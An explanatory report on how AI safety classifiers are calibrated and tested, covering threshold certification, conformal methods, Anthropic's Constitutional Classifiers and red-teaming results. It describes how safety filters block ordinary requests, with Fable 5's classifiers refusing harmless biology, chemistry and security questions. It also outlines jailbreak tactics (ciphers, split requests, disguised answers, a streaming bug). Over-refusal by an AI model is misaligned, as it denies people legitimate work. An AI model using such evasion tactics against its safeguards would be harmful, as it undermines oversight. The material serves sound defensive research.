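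Real developers don't know the curves, so they have to estimate the miss rate from harmful examples. A threshold that lets through 5% of the examples often has a true miss rate above 5%, because a sample is about as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true miss rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

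Their own method, the umbrella algorithm, leaves room for bad luck:

1. Hold back some of the harmful examples and train the classifier on everything else.
2. Score the n held-back examples and sort them from least to most suspicious.
3. Place the threshold just below the j-th lowest score, so that j − 1 of the examples slip through. Choose the largest j for which a classifier with a missed-harm rate of α would have at most a δ chance of missing so few.

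This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation run backwards. In the same simulation, the classifiers met the ceiling at least as often as promised.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scores are, and *HNPclassifier* (2026) makes the same point for an extension with several grades of severity. Even a program that assigns scores at random can have a certified missed-harm rate of 5% if it refuses about 95% of all requests. A worse classifier can keep the same bound on missed harm, but it refuses more harmless requests. Tong and colleagues find the threshold with the fewest false refusals for a given scoring method, but they stress that nobody can prove the scoring method itself optimal without assumptions about the data.

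In one of their real examples, a shortage of positive cases limits the bound. They predicted state-led mass killings from 6,365 historical observations, of which only 60 preceded a killing. If half of those 60 are held back and the classifier misses none of those 30, the lowest ceiling that can be put on its miss rate at 90% confidence is still 7.4%. They suggested a ceiling of 20% for their best method, provided that users could accept a false alarm rate of up to 40%.

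Standard ways of setting the threshold also fail with language models. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses language models to screen emails for phishing and bounds the opposite error, the share of legitimate emails flagged. With a target of 1%, the standard methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one model, Claude, overshot it by 3 points. A threshold with a finite-sample correction stayed within the target. In the paper's example, even a rise from 1% to 1.5% increases needless reviews from 500 to 750 a day.

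### Testing several candidates

A developer can also vary the written policy or swap one guard model for another, but these options can't be ordered from strict to lenient as thresholds can. Testing many of them on the same examples makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If 20 candidates all miss slightly more harm than the ceiling allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

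*Learn then Test* (2021) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing, where the hypothesis for each candidate is that its missed-harm rate exceeds α. The procedure certifies a candidate only if its test rejects that hypothesis, and it makes the tests strict enough that the chance of certifying even one candidate with a rate above α is at most δ. The developer can then pick any certified candidate, such as the one with the fewest false refusals.

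The simplest way to tighten the tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. The number of harmful examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Certifying a ceiling of 1% with no observed misses takes 299 harmful examples for one candidate and 597 for 20 candidates, all tested on the same examples.

Another way is to test the candidates in an order fixed in advance, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad candidate only if it passes the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) scans 200 thresholds this way and points out that the guarantee holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the scan. But an order that begins with poor candidates may certify nothing, so it makes sense to start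 with the strictest.

### A bound that holds on average

Conformal risk control promises less and therefore needs fewer examples. It keeps the average loss at or below α, where the average runs over both the next request and the calibration set that the developer happened to draw. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that methods of this family work regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of the data. For missed harm, the rule is to choose the most lenient threshold at which

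(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of misses among n harmful examples. The extra 1 allows for the next harmful request, which the classifier might miss.

The difference between the two promises is easiest to see with a ceiling of 1%.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed, 95% confidence | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Chance that the average method's threshold is really above 1% |
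|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | no certificate possible | 0 | 37% |
| 299 | 0 | 2 | 42% |
| 999 | 4 | 9 | 46% |
| 9,999 | 83 | 99 | 49% |

Conformal risk control keeps the rate of missed harm within the 1% ceiling only on average across samples, so a developer has a substantial chance of deploying a threshold that exceeds it. As the sample grows, this chance approaches one half, as with the obvious approach in the simulations of Tong and colleagues, but the excess over 1% becomes very small.

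A bound that holds on average over calibration sets may be good enough for a company that sets hundreds of thresholds, one for each language and subject, and cares about the total missed harm. It is a poor fit for a single threshold that guards against requests about nerve agents, because the company draws that threshold's calibration set only once.

Readers have to check whether a paper's guarantee bounds the expected loss or holds with high probability. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses conformal risk control to hold back unreliable answers, correctly states the method's guarantee as a bound on an expected loss. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* describes the same method as keeping an expected risk below α "with high probability", which confuses the two kinds of guarantee.

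The denominators also differ. Pang and colleagues' loss is the share of all answers that are both bad and released, while the other paper's risk is the share of released answers that are bad. Neither is the missed-harm rate. To bound that rate, a developer has to calibrate on harmful examples alone.

### Certified prompts for language-model judges

Methods that set a threshold need a score, and many guardrails don't provide one. Jawad and colleagues note that some services return only a yes or no, and that the interface to Claude doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities. If the classifier is a general-purpose language model prompted to answer BLOCK or ALLOW, the developer can still change the prompt. Jawad and colleagues certify such prompts with 90% confidence.

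The first procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), closely follows *Learn then Test*. A prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts from the training data. CPS runs each prompt on separate certification data and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for it with δ divided by 20, so each test has a 0.5% chance of error. It keeps the prompts whose bound is at most α and picks the one that allows the most harmless inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing.

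The second, CRISP, keeps writing. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt so that it allows more harmless inputs, and rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt so that it blocks more attacks. This creates a statistical problem, since the later prompts depend on how the earlier ones did on the certification data, and a long enough search could tailor a prompt to that data. CRISP therefore rations access:

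- It first computes a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above α.
- Otherwise it consults the certification data. If the training bound was the more cautious of the two, the search learns only that.
- If not, the search gets a rounded figure, and CRISP charges the disclosure to a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

The researchers tested both procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains documents, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. Deepset contains direct attempts to hijack a model, and the other two contain answers that leak a confidential system prompt or private information. The researchers used 20% of each dataset to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test. The judges were two small OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini. The table has the test results for BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini.

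| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 90% |
| ProTeGi, a prompt optimiser without a ceiling | 19% | 80% |
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | 15% | 86% |
| CPS, α = 10% | 6% | 84% |
| CRISP, α = 10% | 2% | 58% |
| CPS, α = 20% | 12% | 86% |
| CRISP, α = 20% | 11% | 86% |
| CPS, α = 30% | 25% | 88% |
| CRISP, α = 30% | 20% | 86% |

Every certified prompt stayed at or below its ceiling on the test data for all four datasets. For CRISP, raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% increased the share of harmless inputs allowed from 58% to 86%, and the share had already reached 86% at a ceiling of 20%. CPS allowed 84% while meeting the 10% ceiling, so CRISP's 58% was low because its search had found a needlessly strict prompt.

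CPS certified nothing in 4 of the 12 combinations of judge, attack dataset and ceiling, whereas CRISP always certified something. Two of the four failures were on Deepset with a ceiling of 10%, where the certification data held only 149 attacks. Under the Clopper–Pearson formula, a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still qualify. The limit would have been 9 if CPS had tested one prompt instead of 20. The other two failures were on BIPIA, which had 903 attacks. A prompt could miss 67 of those (7.4%) and still qualify for a 10% ceiling, so CPS more likely failed there because none of the 20 prompts was strict enough.

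To test how often the guarantee holds, the researchers redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and reran CRISP, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. With a 20% ceiling on missed attacks, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and all 49 passed the final test. With a 30% ceiling, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all 50 passed. The theory required only 90%, and the average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the ceilings allowed, so CRISP appears conservative. But all 50 draws came from the same pool of documents, so the results confirm the statistical guarantee but provide little evidence about attacks from other sources.

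The guarantee for harmless inputs is much looser. For CPS on BIPIA, the paper's formula guarantees that the chosen prompt is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt in the pool, if the developer accepts another 10% chance of error. There is no bound on how much better a prompt outside the pool could be.

Ceilings of 10% to 30% are also far higher than a developer would want for catastrophic misuse. With the same 903 attacks, CPS could certify a ceiling of 1% only for a prompt that missed at most one. With Deepset's 149 attacks, it couldn't certify a ceiling below 3.5% even for a prompt that missed none.

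### A certificate inherits the errors of its labels

The calculations take for granted that somebody knows which examples are harmful. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, show what can happen when a guard model supplies that knowledge. In their system, the guard checks an answer claim by claim as the language model writes it. If a claim looks too risky, the system deletes it and has the model write another. They then certify an upper bound on the risk of the answers, which they define as

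risk = 1 − (the guard's probability that the answer is safe).

The same guard thus filters the answers and defines the risk, so the certified risk leaves out any harm that the guard misses. Suppose the language model would write 200 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the guard flags 100 of them but rates the other 100 as certainly safe. The system rewrites the 100 flagged answers, and the guard then rates every answer as safe. With enough data, the certified risk can come close to zero even though 100 answers in 1,000 are still unsafe.

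Kang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to break the model's defences. Every configuration certified for a risk of 10% stayed below 10%, again as scored by the guard. They acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality and coverage of this external classifier. The result is still useful to someone who trusts the guard, because it supports conclusions about new answers from the same source as those already checked, but it doesn't establish whether the guard's scores are accurate.

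Their main theorem is also worded as if each answer's risk were below the bound with probability 1 − δ, but the proof bounds only the mean risk. A mean risk of 10% is compatible with one answer in ten being certainly unsafe.

Human labellers can cause the same trouble. If they fail to recognise a share q of harmful requests, those requests never enter the calibration set, and the classifier may miss every one. The true missed-harm rate can then be as high as

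(1 − q)α + q.

With α = 1% and q = 5%, that is about 6%. More examples from the same labellers won't reveal the problem.

Errors in the other direction are safer but cause more false refusals. Yao, Rava and colleagues studied the umbrella algorithm with randomly wrong labels in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021). One of their simulations uses the same two bell curves as before, but 15% of the examples labelled as harmful are really harmless. Those examples have low scores, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to catch them. With plenty of data, the true missed-harm rate falls to 0.6%, far below the 5% ceiling, and false refusals rise from 36% to 70%.

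Their remedy is to correct the threshold for the mislabelled examples, but the developer must know a lower bound on how common they are. Even a best estimate that is right on average isn't enough. When it overstates how common the errors are, the correction can push the threshold too high, and Yao and colleagues found that the guarantee then fails. The correction also assumes that the labellers' mistakes are random, which isn't true of labellers who can't read a cipher and so make the same mistake every time.

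The same limit applies to a guard with well-calibrated probabilities, such as ProbGuard. Huang and colleagues themselves trained the model that judged which endings were unsafe. If that judge also supplied the labels used to certify a threshold, the certificate would bound the guard's disagreement with the judge rather than missed harm.

### Which requests the bound covers

Even with perfect labels, the bound applies only to harmful requests like those in the calibration set. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the population of harmful requests the classifier will face, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Generated examples fit this assumption poorly. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 paraphrases of each of 300 harmful requests, and the classifier blocks all 30,000. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.01%. But if the classifier nearly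 always treats paraphrases of the same request alike, the developer has in effect tested only 300 examples, and the ceiling should be about 1%.

The classifier must also stay as it was during certification. Jawad and colleagues had their judges always choose the most likely next word, so that the same input got the same answer, and they leave judges with random answers to future work. When their program can't interpret a judge's reply, it allows the request. This fixed rule doesn't invalidate the bound, because each attack that gets through this way counts as a miss. A new version of the judge model or a new mix of attacks needs a new certificate, and no certificate of this kind covers an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds.

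Like the limit on false refusals for boxes, α is an average, so a classifier that meets a 1% ceiling could still let through every request about nerve agents if those made up 1% of the harmful total. A separate bound for each subject would prevent this. With 50 subjects, a 1% ceiling for each and 95% confidence that all 50 hold, the Bonferroni correction requires 688 harmful examples per subject with no misses. The total is 34,400 examples, more than a single overall ceiling of 0.01% would need.

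## How much missed harm falls, and at what price, in tested systems

Certifying a very low missed-harm rate takes tens of thousands of harmful examples, and the certificate doesn't cover new attack methods. Researchers who build and test whole systems have therefore relied on other evidence, such as error counts on test sets, refusal rates on real traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. These figures often come from different versions of a system, so a paper may report a low missed-harm rate for one version and a low refusal rate for another.

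### The injury filter of 2022

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early example from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a system meant to continue stories without introducing injuries. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. If the proposal seemed at all likely to introduce an injury, a classifier rejected it and the model proposed another. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because people without special training can recognise them.

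The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. Human raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and the filtered ones had to win more than 48% of the time, counting ties as half a win and allowing for sampling error. The resulting threshold was about 0.18%, and the filter rejected any continuation that scored above it.

On 100,033 new snippets, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones and falsely rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. Raters still chose the filtered continuations 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

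The many false rejections did little harm because the model could write another sentence. The filter rejected 50–60% of the proposals, so the system typically needed two or more attempts per sentence, which mainly added computing time. A classifier that checks responses could also have the model try again, since a harmless question usually has many acceptable answers. This wouldn't work for a classifier that reads only requests, because a chatbot that blocks a student's question can't replace it with a different one. Ziegler and colleagues left open whether such strict thresholds would do as little harm in other tasks.

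The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 0.26% on the missed-harm rate, with 95% confidence, based on 2 misses in 2,447. That bound doesn't cover sentences written to fool the classifier.

The researchers also studied such attacks by paying contractors to write injurious snippets that the classifier would accept, then retrained it on the results. Contractors later had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the retrained one, compared with 20 and 44 minutes without it. During the retraining rounds, an attack counted if it scored below 5%, so these times may understate how hard it is to fool the filter at its much stricter final threshold.

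The original classifier had also missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets, so the test on ordinary stories showed no difference between the two classifiers, even though one took twice as long to fool as the other. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team's retrospective, describes the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. Retraining made failures rarer and, in one researcher's blind ratings, somewhat milder. But team members who attacked the classifiers themselves found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

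### Training from a written list

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's 2025 system, start from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version lists producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals as harmful. Its harmless list includes household chemicals, school laboratory work and the chemistry of baking. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an identity card, because this classifier should judge only one subject.

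A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. If a new kind of misuse appears, they can change the list of categories and generate new examples.

The harmless list reduces missed harm as well as false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that including it improved attack detection by over 40%. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to stay under the cap on false refusals, and more attacks get through.

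The classifiers' instructions also include a conservative rule to flag any text they find completely unintelligible and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content. This covers ciphers that a linear classifier might score as safe, provided that the instructed classifier recognises them as ciphers. The rule also makes refusing a child's secret-code puzzle a correct decision, so a test set labelled by the same rule wouldn't count it as a false refusal.

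### Three versions with different results

Sharma and colleagues report results for three versions of the system.

| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% | red-teaming by 183 active participants |
| Improved version for the same weapons | about 1.74% | replayed attacks from that red-teaming |
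| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | generated attacks, whose success fell from 86% to 4.4% |

Red-teamers spent the thousands of hours in the paper's title attacking the prototype. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants received ten target questions and a description of the system, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after feedback. A language model scored the answers, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as those of a model without safeguards.

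None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. The total effort was an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

The scoring could both overstate and understate what attackers could achieve. Some participants scored points with very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent, and the researchers think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But participants needed only half the detail in an answer to get paid for it, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

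The researchers also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker. In their model, a weapon requires a series of steps, and each step succeeds with probability 95% after a detailed answer and 50% after a partial one. They assume that an attacker gets detailed answers 60% of the time and partial ones otherwise, so the chance of success per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about 0.0002% with safeguards. This calculation assumes that no one can retry a failed step, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. With one independent retry per step, the chances rise to about 88% without safeguards and 6.6% with them, so the safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of 13 instead of tens of thousands.

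The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which made it impractical. To test the improved version, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. These had succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% of the time against the prototype's classifiers, and they succeeded even less often against the improved ones. However, the red-teamers had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses if they had been attacking the improved version.

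The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from the third version. The researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons, disguised them with combinations of jailbreaks, ciphers and translations, and kept the prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Anthropic's summary gives the number of prompts as 10,000, while the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681, built with techniques absent from the training data.

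These attacks vary in form but cover only ten questions, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent requests would. The researchers also chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, without the umbrella algorithm's allowance for chance. The 4.4% is therefore a measurement on these attacks, not a certified upper bound.

In a system that shows answers as the model writes them, a block can also come too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, then had a language model check the part a user would already have seen. That part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attack attempts. A test that counts only whether the classifier eventually blocked the answer would miss these cases.

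The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average of 0.38 points covers large differences between subjects. The model itself refused 3.6% of ordinary chats about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They falsely refused 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in the GPQA benchmark, compared with 1.50% of the easier ones in the MMLU benchmark. Larger classifiers made fewer false refusals at the same level of protection, so some of these errors probably reflect a poor understanding of chemistry.

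### Judging the whole exchange

The first generation used one classifier for requests and another for responses, so attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or have the model disguise its answer. Such tricks often make the model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two tricks reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The researchers worry about how much the loss varies, because someone may find a disguise that barely reduces the model's capability.

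An exchange classifier makes such disguises easier to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues tested one against the older design, then added two systems meant to use less compute. In their table, a high-risk failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk failures found | Red-teaming queries | Production queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
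|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The two sets of headline figures for this work come from two different systems in the table. The 0.036% refusal rate and the 569,000 queries are from the cascade without a probe. The 0.05% refusal rate and the 1,700 hours of red-teaming are from the production system, and these are the figures in Cunningham and colleagues' abstract in the ICLR 2026 proceedings. No one tested a system with both the lower refusal rate and the production system's low compute use.

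Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), a post for general readers, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is an increase in the share of conversations refused, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the production system reduced refusals by about a third. The production system refused more queries than the cascade without a probe. The probe's clearest advantage was that it used an eighth of that cascade's compute.

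The evidence that the new designs are more robust is also weaker than it looks in the table. Red-teamers found about half as many failures per query in the exchange classifier as in the older design. But even if the two were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 15% for the production system, and it falls to about 4.5% only when all three newer systems are pooled, with 8 failures in 993,000 queries.

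These calculations treat the queries as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The campaigns also differed, in that participants testing the last two systems received sample questions with scoring guides, and the rewards favoured universal attacks more strongly. These changes should have made serious failures easier to find, so the newer systems may have improved more than the raw rates suggest.

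### How a cascade changes the arithmetic

In a cascade, the first classifier sends suspicious exchanges to a second one instead of refusing them. Suppose the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share m₂ of the harmful ones it receives. The first stage escalates a share e of harmless exchanges, and the second refuses a share f of those. Then

missed-harm rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂),

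false-refusal rate = e × f.

In an invented example, 100 of one million exchanges are harmful. The first stage flags 98% of them and 5.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage blocks 97% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.9% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 98 | about 55,000 |
| Refused by the second stage | about 95 | about 495 |

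The first stage would turn away 55,000 harmless users if it refused everything it flagged, but in a cascade only about 495 of them are refused. The developer can therefore lower the first stage's threshold until it catches nearly all known attacks, which mainly adds computing time. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

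A similar sum gives the compute a cascade uses. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange and the first uses c, the cascade uses about c + e, because nearly all escalated exchanges are harmless. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, for a total of about 0.43 units. The production system's probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units. The first total is about eight times the second, as the researchers report.

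A second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage has let through. If the second stage's decisions stay the same, adding a first stage can only increase missed harm and reduce false refusals, or leave them unchanged.

False refusals may hardly fall, because harmless requests that look suspicious to one classifier often look suspicious to another. Suppose the second classifier would refuse 0.05% of all harmless traffic if it ran alone, and the first stage flags all of those requests. The second stage then refuses about 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives, and the cascade's false-refusal rate is still 0.05%. A developer who assumed independent errors would multiply the 5.5% of harmless traffic that the first stage flags by 0.05% and expect a rate 18 times lower.

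The production system also uses the probe in the final decision. With z as the score before the formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, it computes

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

If the probe gives an escalated exchange a 3 and the classifier gives it a −1, the combined score is 1.2, so the exchange still counts as more likely harmful than not. Combining scores helps when the two make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the second-stage classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with another fine-tuned classifier's, and the probe and second-stage classifier together blocked more attacks than either alone.

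The probe is only a linear classifier on the activations, yet it did almost as well as the fine-tuned classifier on about 7,000 recorded attacks. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifier did. These false alarms would matter little in a first stage, but here the probe's score has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision, so some of them could become refusals.

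The probe can also cause false refusals because it computes a new score at every token, and a single high score can stop an answer. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, a 600-token answer would have a 0.6% chance of being cut off, 12 times the production system's refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens to reduce the effect of isolated spikes. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later became dangerous. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks at a fixed refusal rate.

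### What the share of refused traffic counts

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure also includes correctly blocked attacks. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

share refused = π × (1 − missed-harm rate) + (1 − π) × false-refusal rate.

If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 95% of those, correct blocks make up 0.0095% of traffic and the false-refusal rate is about 0.04%. If harmful queries were five times as common, correct blocks would account for almost all of the 0.05% of queries refused. When harmful queries are rare, the overall refusal share is an approximate upper limit on the false-refusal rate, but someone has to judge the refused queries to find the rate itself.

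The 0.05% also leaves out refusals by the language model itself. It comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system ran alongside the real service, so it can't show how people would have responded to the system's refusals.

### What red-teaming can establish

A single successful attack proves that a system can fail, but a failed search for one is harder to interpret. The bounds in the previous section don't apply to such a search, because they require a random sample from a defined population of harmful requests, and red-teamers choose each attempt after seeing the result of the last one.

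One could treat the people as the sample instead. If none of 183 participants finds a universal jailbreak, the formula for zero misses gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people, or 160 in 10,000, would find one with similar effort. This assumes that the participants resemble future attackers, which is doubtful for volunteers selected partly for their ethical judgement.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is compatible with none among 183, even if the two systems were equally strong.

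The conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a real weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

The results also depend on who searches for jailbreaks. In the paid campaign against the two-stage cascade, no attack produced answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the campaign did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

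Red-teaming can also expose faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. In one report against the 2025 prototype, the classifier flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A certified missed-harm rate for that classifier would have been correct even though users would still have received the text.

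The production system's one failure in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, measures how often people found a new high-risk attack while searching, so it is not a missed-harm rate either. Once someone has found an attack that works on most questions, they can reuse it on other questions and share it, so the missed-harm rate for requests that use it may be close to 100% until the developer fixes the weakness.

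## What false refusals cost, and ways to make them cheaper

Two services with the same false refusal rate can affect their users very differently. Suppose each service makes a false refusal in 5% of conversations, and every user has 20 conversations a month. If the refusals are spread randomly across conversations, about 64% of users get at least one in a month, but fewer than 2% get more than three. If they all fall on one profession that makes up 5% of users, members of that profession get one in every conversation and the other 95% of users get none.

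Real refusals are closer to the second pattern. Most users would hardly have noticed Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, but a chemist would have found about a quarter of graduate-level questions blocked and might have given up on the product.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately accepted this kind of concentration. Its new Claude Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company gives only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes the safeguards meant to make Fable fit for general release. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request,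 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards fire in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company's earlier production system refused 0.05% of queries, but the two rates aren't comparable because one counts sessions and the other counts queries. If each query had an independent 0.26% chance of being flagged, about 5% of 20-query sessions would contain at least one flag. Both figures include correct interventions.

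*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a safety margin. The threshold sits well below the score at which requests begin to look doubtful, and the margin is the band of scores in between. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable than for any earlier launch.

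A wide margin catches more harmful requests in general, and it also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a plainly harmful request has a score of z = 4 (before scores are converted to the range from 0 to 1), and a disguise lowers it to 1. A threshold at 2 lets the disguised request through, while a threshold at 0 still blocks it. To get past the lower threshold with the same disguise, an attacker would have to start with a request that scored below 3, which is less likely to be dangerous. Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. But a wide margin is little help against a disguise that lowers the score by 10.

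In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and legitimate work can look much the same as dangerous work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this similarity by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic needed more time to build a classifier that could draw finer distinctions, and waiting would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

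Users soon found that clearly harmless requests set off the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" set off the biosecurity filter. In Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security researcher Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

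*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small anonymous test that measured a false-refusal rate, which complaints don't provide. The test gave Fable and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus answered them all. Fable's classifiers blocked 43: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

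The test's headline finding, that school biology fared worse than virology, is weakly supported. Only four of the 30 questions in these two subjects were answered, all in virology, and chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time. The contrast between subjects with many blocks and subjects with none is far too large to be due to chance. The absence of blocks in computer security doesn't contradict Palmiotti, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from practical security work.

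Critics also objected to blocks that were less absurd. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker one. Security researchers have to study attacks to stop them, so a filter on the subject hinders their work. Anthropic didn't dispute that the blocks were frustrating. It disagreed with the critics mainly about the alternative. Anthropic compared its wide margin with holding Fable back, while the critics compared it with a narrower filter. Choosing between those comparisons requires knowing how much more harm a narrower filter would have missed, and Anthropic's announcements don't include that figure.

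### A wider margin in July and a narrower one in August

On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

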